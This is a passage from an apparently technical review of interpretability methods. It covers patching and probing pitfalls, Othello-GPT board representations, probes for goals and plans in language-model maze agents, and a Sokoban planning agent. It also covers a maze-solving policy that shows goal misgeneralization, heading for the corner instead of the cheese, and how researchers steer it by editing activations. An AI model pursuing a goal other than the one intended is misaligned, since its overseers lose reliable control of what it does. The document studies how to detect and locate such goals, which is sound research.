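When the gradient has the same direction for all pairs of inputs, one angle determines how far a learned direction can go. If θ is the angle between w and the average change in the state,

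largest possible effect / effect of the whole state = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

An angle of 45° gives a ratio of 1.21, as in the example. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in the final state, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. In the three-unit network, the ratio is about 2.1, so the most effective direction would raise the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source input gives only 5.

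### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested the final layer's state at the last token, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They call this effect T and measure it by the change in the margin between the two answers. They tested 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion weights, on 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and indirect objects.

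With cross-entropy training, the effect of DAS was reliably above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the source answer rises, even after the patch has matched the source run. When training started from the same directions but used a squared error aimed at T, the median distance from T was only 3.0%.

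The exceptions also fit this explanation. In 28 combinations, some direction could exceed T, but the one trained with cross-entropy didn't. All but one of these combinations came from grammar tasks in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), where the base answer is always "ever" and already has a probability below 1%. Lowering that answer's logit would widen the margin but barely change the cross-entropy, so training would do little to lower it.

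Another possible explanation is that the input pairs differ in some second way that weakens the whole state's effect. In six of the tasks, the source sentence has a different noun as well as a different grammatical number (singular or plural). Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differ only in number, and the excess was about the same size.

### Effects where the network has none

Inside the network, whole-state patching at one place usually produces only part of T, so its effect there has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 18,221 places in six smaller models, where a place is one part of the sentence at one layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. The median of these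 DAS effects was 0.04 T, but one in ten exceeded 0.43 T.

Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. A learned direction can make later heads attend to a position they would otherwise mostly ignore. Holding all later attention weights at their base values removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

Squared error with T as the target produced nearly as much excess as cross-entropy. When the target was instead the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, the learned direction's effect ended up close to it. This is good evidence that the objective sets the size of a learned effect, but matching a target doesn't show that the learned direction is the one the network uses.

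### Rereading a benchmark

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, ranks seven localization methods on 29 grammar tasks by how strongly their patches change the output. DAS came first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affected 19 of the tasks. With the error corrected, probes and differences between average states scored close to whole-state patching, while DAS stayed well above it.

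They then rebuilt the maps in six models and looked at the places where DAS scored best. DAS beat whole-state patching there by as much as its entire lead in the ranking, so it had won by having a bigger effect at each place, not by finding better places. CausalGym's own control subtracts the score a method gets with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models.

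The benchmark's conclusions about the models held up better than its ranking of methods. In the one map that Tanyel and Ayvaz checked in detail, the route CausalGym had inferred through the network still passed through the places where whole-state patching had its largest effects.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever someone reports a learned effect.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever setting gives the place the larger effect.
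2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

They also advise repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of the check in Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", with effects as multiples of T.

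| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | Mostly excess, through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | No evidence of use |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | Excess, not through attention |

Other researchers use different controls. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), for example, reports only how far a learned set of directions outperforms a random set and a baseline for leaked information. The random set shows the effect of an arbitrary patch, but it isn't trained to have a large effect, so it can't show how much of the learned set's effect comes from such training.

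The theory behind the check is less reliable inside the network than at its end. For the final state, the first-order estimate of the whole-state effect was typically within a few percent of T. At 4,894 places inside the network, at least one training run produced a larger effect than the theory allows, mostly through attention. The check compares two measured effects, so it doesn't rely on this approximation. But the sum rule covers only parts at right angles to one another, and the tests inside the network used single directions and mostly small models.

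Whole-state patching can also miss real structure. If the +3 and the −2 came from two working mechanisms, such as a name mover and a head that suppresses copying, the total of 1 would hide both. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison can't decide between the interpretations of Makelov and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues. The comparison also misses effects that appear only when three or more parts of a sentence change together.

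A direction can have a ratio of one or less and still be the wrong one. In the three-unit network, the mixed direction combines a disconnected unit with a dormant one, but it would pass the check because it gives an output of 5, the same as the whole state.

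## Board states in Othello-GPT and goals in language-model agents: what probes miss and what they add

Probes go wrong in different ways from distributed alignment search, because training a probe doesn't reward a large effect on the network's output. A probe can miss information that the network stores in a form the researcher didn't expect, or it can succeed by computing something that the network never computes. The best-documented example of the first error comes from a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Both errors can also occur when researchers probe language-model agents for goals and plans.

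### A network that tracks a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "E3", with no boards or rules, and the only task was to predict a legal next move. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still erred only 0.02% of the time.

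In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. Legal moves therefore depend on the current board, which the network would have to compute from the list of moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. A probe that labelled every square empty would be wrong 47% of the time. The table shows the probes' lowest error rate at any layer.

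| Probe | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 1.7% | 25.4% |

Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one, while nonlinear probes did far better. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from black and white to "mine" and "yours" (the current player's discs and the opponent's). Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy and finds that the linear probe works even on an Othello network with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World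 Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that they all learn the board layout.

### Why the first linear probe failed

A disc's colour depends on who owns it and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine and 0 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and 0 if white is. There are four cases.

| m | t | Colour of the disc |
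|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black |
| 0 | 0 | Black |
| 1 | 0 | White |
| 0 | 1 | White |

The disc is white when exactly one of m and t is 1, a relation known as exclusive-or. Suppose the network stores m and t as two separate numbers. A linear probe calculates a score a·m + b·t + c and answers "black" if the score is positive. To get all four cases right, it needs

a + b + c > 0 and c > 0 (the black discs)

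a + c < 0 and b + c < 0 (the white discs)

Adding the two conditions for black gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the two for white gives a + b + 2c < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of a, b and c works. If the four cases are equally common, the usual training method does no better than guessing, because its best fit gives every disc a 50% chance of being black.

A linear probe can easily tell whether a square is empty, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that identifies the 53% of squares that are empty and guesses the colour of the rest would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, which is roughly the accuracy that Nanda and colleagues measured.

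The failure did show that the network had no direction devoted to colour. Such a direction would have represented a third number, which a linear probe could have read. But the failure did not show whether the network tracked the board. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem natural to a person looking at a board but the rules treat the two players symmetrically. Separate probes for black's turns and white's turns would also have avoided the problem, because colour and ownership carry the same information when t is fixed.

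### Editing the board

Both groups also edited the network's internal states to test whether it uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the state step by step until their nonlinear probe output a different colour for one square. Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the state. Both then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrong or missing move as an error.

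| Change to one square | Errors with no edit | Edit through the nonlinear probe | Adding the linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues also edited the network to represent boards that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves, because its predictions followed the edited boards even though such boards could not have appeared in training.

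The edits worked only when they covered several layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, the output of a probe on the layer just after the first edit returned to the original colour, and this reversal stopped only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that information written by earlier layers may still be in the residual stream, or that the network may be showing the Hydra effect, but they didn't test which is right.

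Othello-GPT can probably also find legal moves without using its board representation. From about the middle of the game, the network often has the right set of moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. But editing the board representation in this phase still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use it even when another method could find the legal moves.

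### When the probe does the work

The nonlinear probe succeeded because it could compute colour itself. It needs only two hidden units, which output m + t − 1 and 1 − m − t when those values are positive and 0 otherwise. Their sum is 1 for black discs and 0 for white ones. The probe can therefore identify black discs accurately even if the network never computes colour.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a network's state preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

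selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this with part-of-speech tags and the states of ELMo, an older language model. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one could also learn almost any labelling of words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

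Selectivity depends partly on how easily the probe can identify each word, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, where word identity seems to be harder to read. It still had a selectivity of 20.6 on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's central assumption, that success on the control task comes only from the probe. If it did, the probe should be able to learn the random labels from any representation.

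A control task also has to match the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched in. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they could separate states that recover the answer from states at the same position that don't.

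### Random networks, raw inputs and removal

A trained network can represent a label even when probes score about the same on it as on a random network. Linear probes for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network, but selectivity was much higher for ELMo's layer. This suggests that the two probes reached similar scores by different means, with the one on the untrained network relying more on word identity.

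A baseline can also be so low that almost any probe result would look impressive next to it. On a random Othello network, Li and colleagues' linear probes were right about 73% of the time, but Nanda and colleagues' probes scored at most 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty".

Training the same probe on the raw input tests whether the network's processing made the information any easier to decode. This matters most when the input already contains the answer, as when a prompt includes the whole map of a maze. But a network may use information that it has copied from its input, so equal accuracy on the input and the activations doesn't rule out that the network uses it.

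None of these baselines directly tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks whose training task required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, with networks whose task did not. Probes for the property did about as well on both. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes a more direct test, which is to erase the property from the network's state and check whether its predictions get worse. It found that high probe accuracy often didn't mean that the network used the property for its main task.

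Removal tests can err in the other direction. In the four-case example, no single direction predicts colour, so a method that deletes such directions would have nothing to delete. The network would play as well as before, and the experimenter might conclude that it doesn't use the board. Backup components could also hide a real loss, as GPT-2's backup heads hid the loss of its name movers. A drop in performance is also ambiguous if the deleted directions carried other information.

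### What a failed or successful probe establishes

A failed probe shows that a probe of that kind, trained with those labels and that much data, could not read the label from that part of the network. This is evidence against one way of storing the information. It becomes evidence that the information is missing only as researchers also fail with other labels, more flexible probes and other parts of the network.

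A successful probe shows that the network's internal state contains enough information to predict the label. If the probe also does better than the same probe applied to a random network and to the raw input, training the network has probably made the label easier to read. If the probe is simple and has high selectivity, its success probably depends less on what the probe itself learned. Showing that the network uses the information still requires an intervention, such as the edits to Othello-GPT.

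### A goal in a text maze

The same standards apply to goals, and so far the evidence is weaker. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a maze drawn in text, showing the walls, a goal and the agent's position. The model wrote out its reasoning and then chose one move at a time. They recorded the model's internal states just before and just after the reasoning, and trained probes to predict what each square contained.

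On 11-by-11 mazes, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear probe 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the maze nonlinearly. But their linear probe would have failed even if the model had stored the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers. Its input was the model's state together with the coordinates x and y of the square in question, so its score for "goal" had the form

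score = (a number that depends on the state) + b·x + c·y

The first term is the same for every square in a maze, so the ranking of squares depends only on x and y and doesn't change between mazes. Suppose the goal is at x = 3 in one maze and at x = 5 in another, in the same row. If b is positive, the square at x = 5 gets the higher score in both. Like the black-and-white probe, this one had to combine two quantities in a way that no linear formula can. The Othello probes avoided this difficulty because they had a separate classifier for each square.

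Another of their own results suggests that some spatial information is encoded linearly. When they probed for the number of steps to the goal, a linear probe explained 42% of the variation before reasoning and a nonlinear one 40%. After reasoning, the figures were 47% and 36%.

The nonlinear map usually marked the goal's true square as "goal", but it often marked nearby squares too. Its most likely goal square was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in 15-by-15 mazes.

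### Before and after reasoning

After the model had written its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%. A separate probe for the next ten moves got the next move right 41.5% of the time using states from before the reasoning and 66.5% using states from after it. For sequences of five moves or more, though, the probe was more accurate with states from before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's state away from the layout of the maze and towards the choice of the next move.

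A simpler possible explanation for the improvement is that the text already names the move by the end of the reasoning, and the probe decodes it from there. A baseline trained on the reasoning text would test this, but the paper doesn't report one. It also has no random-network or control-task baseline for the map.

The plan probe's only baseline is random guessing. Before the agent reasoned, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing each move at random. But paths through a maze often continue in a straight line. If an agent repeats its last move 75% of the time, guessing one direction for all five moves would be right in 0.25 × 0.75⁴ = 7.9% of cases. The real repetition rate may be lower, but a baseline has to account for it.

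Arghal and colleagues varied the size of the plan probe. A four-layer probe did no better overall than a two-layer one, which they take as evidence that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself. The result supports their conclusion, but a larger probe can also do worse because it overfits its 3,000 training examples.

They also checked the agent's mistakes against the decoded map, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the map. Some of that agreement could be accidental, and they don't report how many of the mistakes would be optimal on a map with the same amount of random error. Averaged over maze sizes, the agent's moves were optimal 87% of the time on the real maze and 82.5% of the time on the decoded map, so the model must have had information about the maze that the map left out.

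### Patching the maze

To test whether the model uses the information that probes find, Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal so that the best move changed, then patched hidden states from one version of the maze into the other. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while patching every layer at once always changed it. In a control where the best move was the same in both versions, the chosen move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

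A patch can fail at a layer the model uses, because other layers may supply the same information, as in the max function, or because a later layer could recover the original layout from token positions that the patch didn't touch. The successful patches give little evidence about location, because replacing the states of the maze's tokens at every layer is close to replacing the maze in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues conclude only that no single layer they tested controls the choice, and they leave open whether the decoded information affects behaviour.

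### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in a maze where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. They tested their probes on combinations of position, key and door that were not in the training data.

| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
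| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Guessing among the 39 open squares would give the exact position 2.6% of the time and land within one step of it at most 13% of the time. The position results are well above chance, and the fall after reasoning matches what Arghal and colleagues found. The perfect score for the key is less informative because the prompt states whether the agent has it. The main experiments also used one fixed layout, so the goal never moved and no probe could test whether the model represents the goal's location.

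Okcu and colleagues instead estimated how much the model values each state. They fitted a linear function g to the model's internal states so that moves leading to higher values of g were the ones the model tended to choose. On new states, this predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, where guessing would give 25%. They then combined g with the probe's estimate of where the agent is, which they call its belief:

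belief-action gap = (expected g after the best move, given the belief) − (expected g after the chosen move, given the belief)

In a worked example from Okcu and colleagues, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95, a gap of 1.48. Across all 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, even though the decoded position had become less certain. They conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

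This depends heavily on g, which they fitted separately before and after reasoning. The later version predicts the model's moves better, which alone could make the moves look more consistent with it. The two versions may also differ in scale, which could change the gap because it is measured in units of g.

In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues kept the same internal states but fitted g to the moves of a perfect planner, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. They infer that the model's states contain a clearer ordering of good and bad moves than its behaviour shows. But the probe may have learned that ordering itself. In a fixed maze, the best move depends only on the agent's state, and the main maze has just 142 possible states, each described by thousands of numbers. With so many numbers per state, a linear function can give nearly every state its own value. A control task that assigns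 a random best move to each state would show how much of the 96% comes from the probe's own learning.

### Changing the activations and changing the text

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice partway through its reasoning by intervening on the states of the last twelve or so reasoning tokens. A nonlinear probe could predict from these states how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning.

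| Change | How often the model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copy a small part of the state from another decision | 0% |
| Copy the whole state of those tokens | 20.8% |

Edits to the text were far more effective. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in 62.5% of cases where its confidence in the move it eventually made had been at least 95%, and in every case where that confidence had been below 70%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

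The failed edits are weaker evidence than the comparison suggests that a probe can read information that can't be used to control the model. The probe predicted how decided the model was, but the edits tried to change which move it chose, and the model could store these in different places. Copying all twelve token states still left the earlier reasoning in place for later layers to read. Okcu and colleagues say that their results don't show that the information is unused, and that they know of no direction that reliably steers this model and could serve as a positive control.

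The text edits change the input to every layer, so they don't show where the model makes the choice. In Othello-GPT, the edits changed the internal board state that the probes had decoded, and the model's predicted legal moves changed to match. Nobody has yet edited a decoded goal in GPT-OSS-20B this way.

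## A maze-solving agent: a goal stored in many places

A convolutional network that steers a mouse through mazes is much smaller than GPT-OSS-20B and has proved easier to edit. In 2023, researchers found that they could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze by changing one number in the network's internal state. But removing the whole channel containing that number changed the mouse's behaviour only slightly.

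### An agent with two destinations

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Their agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. This is a working version of the red-door example, because seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had always led to the same place in training.

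Langosco and colleagues also trained versions of the agent with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger region around that corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the version with a region of 5 by 5 squares. Going to the corner brought this agent close to the cheese but not always onto it, so training also rewarded it for responding to the cheese itself. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. It takes an image of the whole maze as input and outputs a probability for each move.

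When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues ran it in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the fork and near the corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to matter even after the model accounted for the number of steps, although the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

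### Eleven channels picked by eye

About halfway through the network, the state consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the channels while moving the cheese around a maze. In eleven channels, the high values moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, is positive where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere.

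Researchers can spot different things this way at different layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined earlier layers of one of these maze networks and found no channel that responded only to the cheese.

Mini and colleagues tested their selection of eleven channels by resampling, which means replacing the channels' values with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if it were there. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched.

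The gap is good evidence that the network uses these channels for the position of the cheese. The 11% suggests that they also carry something else. The 40% is harder to judge, because the new position might call for the same move as the old one, and the other 117 channels may still carry the old position. It would help to compare the 40% with how often the move changes when the real cheese moves.

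In a second test, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the agent's move probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes. As a control, they repeated the test with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

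As predicted, the position of the cheese matters only for the cheese-tracking channels. But replacing these channels when the cheese is in the same place still has 70% of the effect of replacing them when it is in a random place, and more effect than replacing random channels. Mini and colleagues say this result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. The measure also averages over many squares where the cheese hardly affects the choice, which could hide large changes at a few important squares.

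### Steering with one activation

To redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position for the target square. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but the edit didn't work for every target. In the comments on an earlier post about the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, one of the researchers guessed that editing about eleven activations in the largest mazes would work for 50% of targets in the top left and 14% of targets in the bottom right.

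For a more systematic measure, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and calculated

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n moves on the shortest path from the start to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised it to 0.695.

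These figures are not success rates. A 20-step path scores 0.71 if 19 of the moves have a probability of 1 and the other has a probability of 0.001, although the agent would almost never complete it. A fairly high score can therefore hide a wrong turn at a fork. Small differences in score can also matter. If every move on a ten-step path had the average probability, the chance of going straight to the target would be 1.3% at 0.647 and 2.6% at 0.695.

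The scores also include squares that the agent would reach anyway. A heatmap of the unedited agent shows high path probabilities along the route from the bottom-left start to the top-right corner. An edit targeting a square on this route can score well without changing anything. Mini and colleagues therefore also divided the score after editing several channels by the score without the edit. The average ratio was above one at every distance from the route, so the edits do have an effect, but the score itself fell as targets got farther away. The paper doesn't give an unedited average to compare with 0.647 and 0.695.

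### What the edits say about location

The edit shows that channel 55 can steer the agent, but not that the goal is located there, because a later layer may combine this channel with many others. Suppose a later unit adds up eleven channels, each with a value of 0.6 where the cheese is, for a total of 6.6. Setting one channel to 5.5 and the rest to 0 gives 83% of that total, while setting one channel alone to 0 lowers the total by only 9%. One channel can then steer the agent almost as well as real cheese, even though it normally supplies a small part of the signal.

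The real network behaves somewhat like this. Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese, so the edit is about nine times larger than what the cheese itself produces. When the researchers set the whole channel to zero, the agent's attraction to the cheese weakened reliably but only slightly. Backup components could also have hidden part of the effect. The eleven channels do differ, though. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seems to work only in certain parts of the maze.

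The small gain from editing ten more channels also fits a redundant signal, but it is weak evidence by itself, because the gain would be small even if those ten channels did nothing. The two edits also differ in strength, and Mini and colleagues tuned both to steer as well as possible.

On average, placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Every later layer gets its input from the edited layer, so copying all 128 channels from a run with the cheese at the target would have exactly the same effect as moving the cheese. The edits therefore had less effect than replacing the whole state would, unlike the learned directions whose effects exceeded those of the whole state.

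Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits outside the eleven channels. They are probably right, but part of the shortfall could be because the edits were crude. Raising one number in each channel doesn't reproduce the pattern that real cheese creates in those channels. Researchers could separate the two explanations by copying in the channels' values from a run with the cheese at the target, then comparing the result with the effect of actually placing cheese there.

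### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers had found channel 55 while studying a broader edit, which they called the cheese vector:

cheese vector = state with the cheese in the maze − state of the same maze without it

They calculated it with the mouse at the start and then subtracted it at every step. At the start, the subtraction leaves exactly the state that the same maze would produce without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the match is no longer exact, but the subtraction still works. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. When they added random numbers of similar size instead, the agent's moves became incoherent.

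The vector seems to hide the cheese at one spot rather than weaken a general attraction to cheese. Adding it didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In a few mazes, the agent still behaved differently than it would have with no cheese.

The vector can change all 128 channels, so its success doesn't locate anything within the layer. It doesn't single out the layer either. One reader of the original post pointed out that the same subtraction on the input image would erase the cheese, and predicted that subtraction would work at almost any layer before the network starts planning its moves.

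In a follow-up post, Turner, who supervised the project, described a similar vector for the corner. It is the difference between the network's activations in a maze with a path added to the extreme top right and its activations in the same maze without that path. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. Subtracting the corner vector did nothing, and Turner could not explain why. The cheese vector also worked on nearly all the other versions of the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained, but not on the one that never went out of its way for cheese.

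### A goal or a belief

Another reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation when it might only encode a belief about the cheese's location. One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that normally contains the cheese, so changing the believed location is one way to change the motivation. The researcher also argued that different channels seem to trigger the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of the cheese's position would not do.

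The reader's objection matters for reading an agent's goals because an agent that avoided cheese would also need to track it, so tracking alone can't distinguish a goal from a belief. The steering edits show that the agent approaches the encoded position, but they change only where it goes. Stronger evidence for a stored goal would be an edit that stops the agent from approaching the cheese while later layers still represent its position correctly. The cheese vector isn't such an edit, because it seems to remove the position as well. The reader also doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent with complicated plans, and the researcher agreed.

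### Closer to the output

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a post from July 2023, examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where several channels correspond to moves instead of places. When the values in channel 121 are high, the agent almost always goes up. If the cheese is in the region used for training, up is nearly always the way to the cheese at those times. If the cheese is elsewhere, the agent still goes up about 95% of the time when the values are high, but it usually misses the cheese.

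Zeroing this channel can therefore help the agent. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, it raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This is good evidence that the channel contributes to the misgeneralization, but the channel is only one of many contributors. In another maze, zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important changed many of the agent's move probabilities, but the agent still headed for the cheese. This second test is unreliable, according to the post, because some of those channels are never near zero in normal runs, including one that ranges from about 20 to 55.

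Probes do little to narrow down where the goal is stored. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a post from 2024, used them to detect whether an empty maze contained cheese. With enough activations they were highly accurate at every layer, which is unsurprising because the cheese is visible in the input image. At the layer with the eleven channels, a single activation was enough. But the cheese changed the agent's moves only when the mouse was near it, so the probes could detect the cheese in many situations where it didn't visibly affect behaviour. The post did not test whether changing the activations the probes used would change the agent's moves.

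*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), a study of transformers trained on mazes, reports that earlier work had struggled to edit features found with linear probes. The study instead uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a state as a combination of a few features from a much larger set.

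## A Sokoban agent: plans read by probes, then found in individual channels

The edits to the maze agent changed its destination. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the destinations are visible and the hard part is finding the route, so researchers have looked for a plan inside Sokoban agents. Two papers used probes to read a plan from the network's state. A third then found much of the plan in individual channels, which provides a way to check the probes' results.

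### The game and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck.

Guez and colleagues introduced the network, DRC(3,3), in 2019. It runs through its three convolutional layers three times before each move. Each layer has two stacks of 32 channels, the hidden state and the cell state. Both carry over from one move to the next, so a plan could persist in them. The network learned by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels and a small penalty for every step. It had no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

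The first hint of planning was that the network solves more levels when it has extra time. The experimenter shows it the opening position several times and ignores the moves it chooses, so its state keeps updating while the board stays the same. For the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024, six of these thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. The agent newly solved 6.9% of the levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved before. Without the extra steps, it had failed the newly solved levels after pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

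The agent also tends to walk in circles near the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with a "do nothing" move that carried a smaller penalty than walking, it replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

This behaviour fits planning, but extra passes through the network might also improve a collection of rules of thumb.

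### Reading a plan square by square

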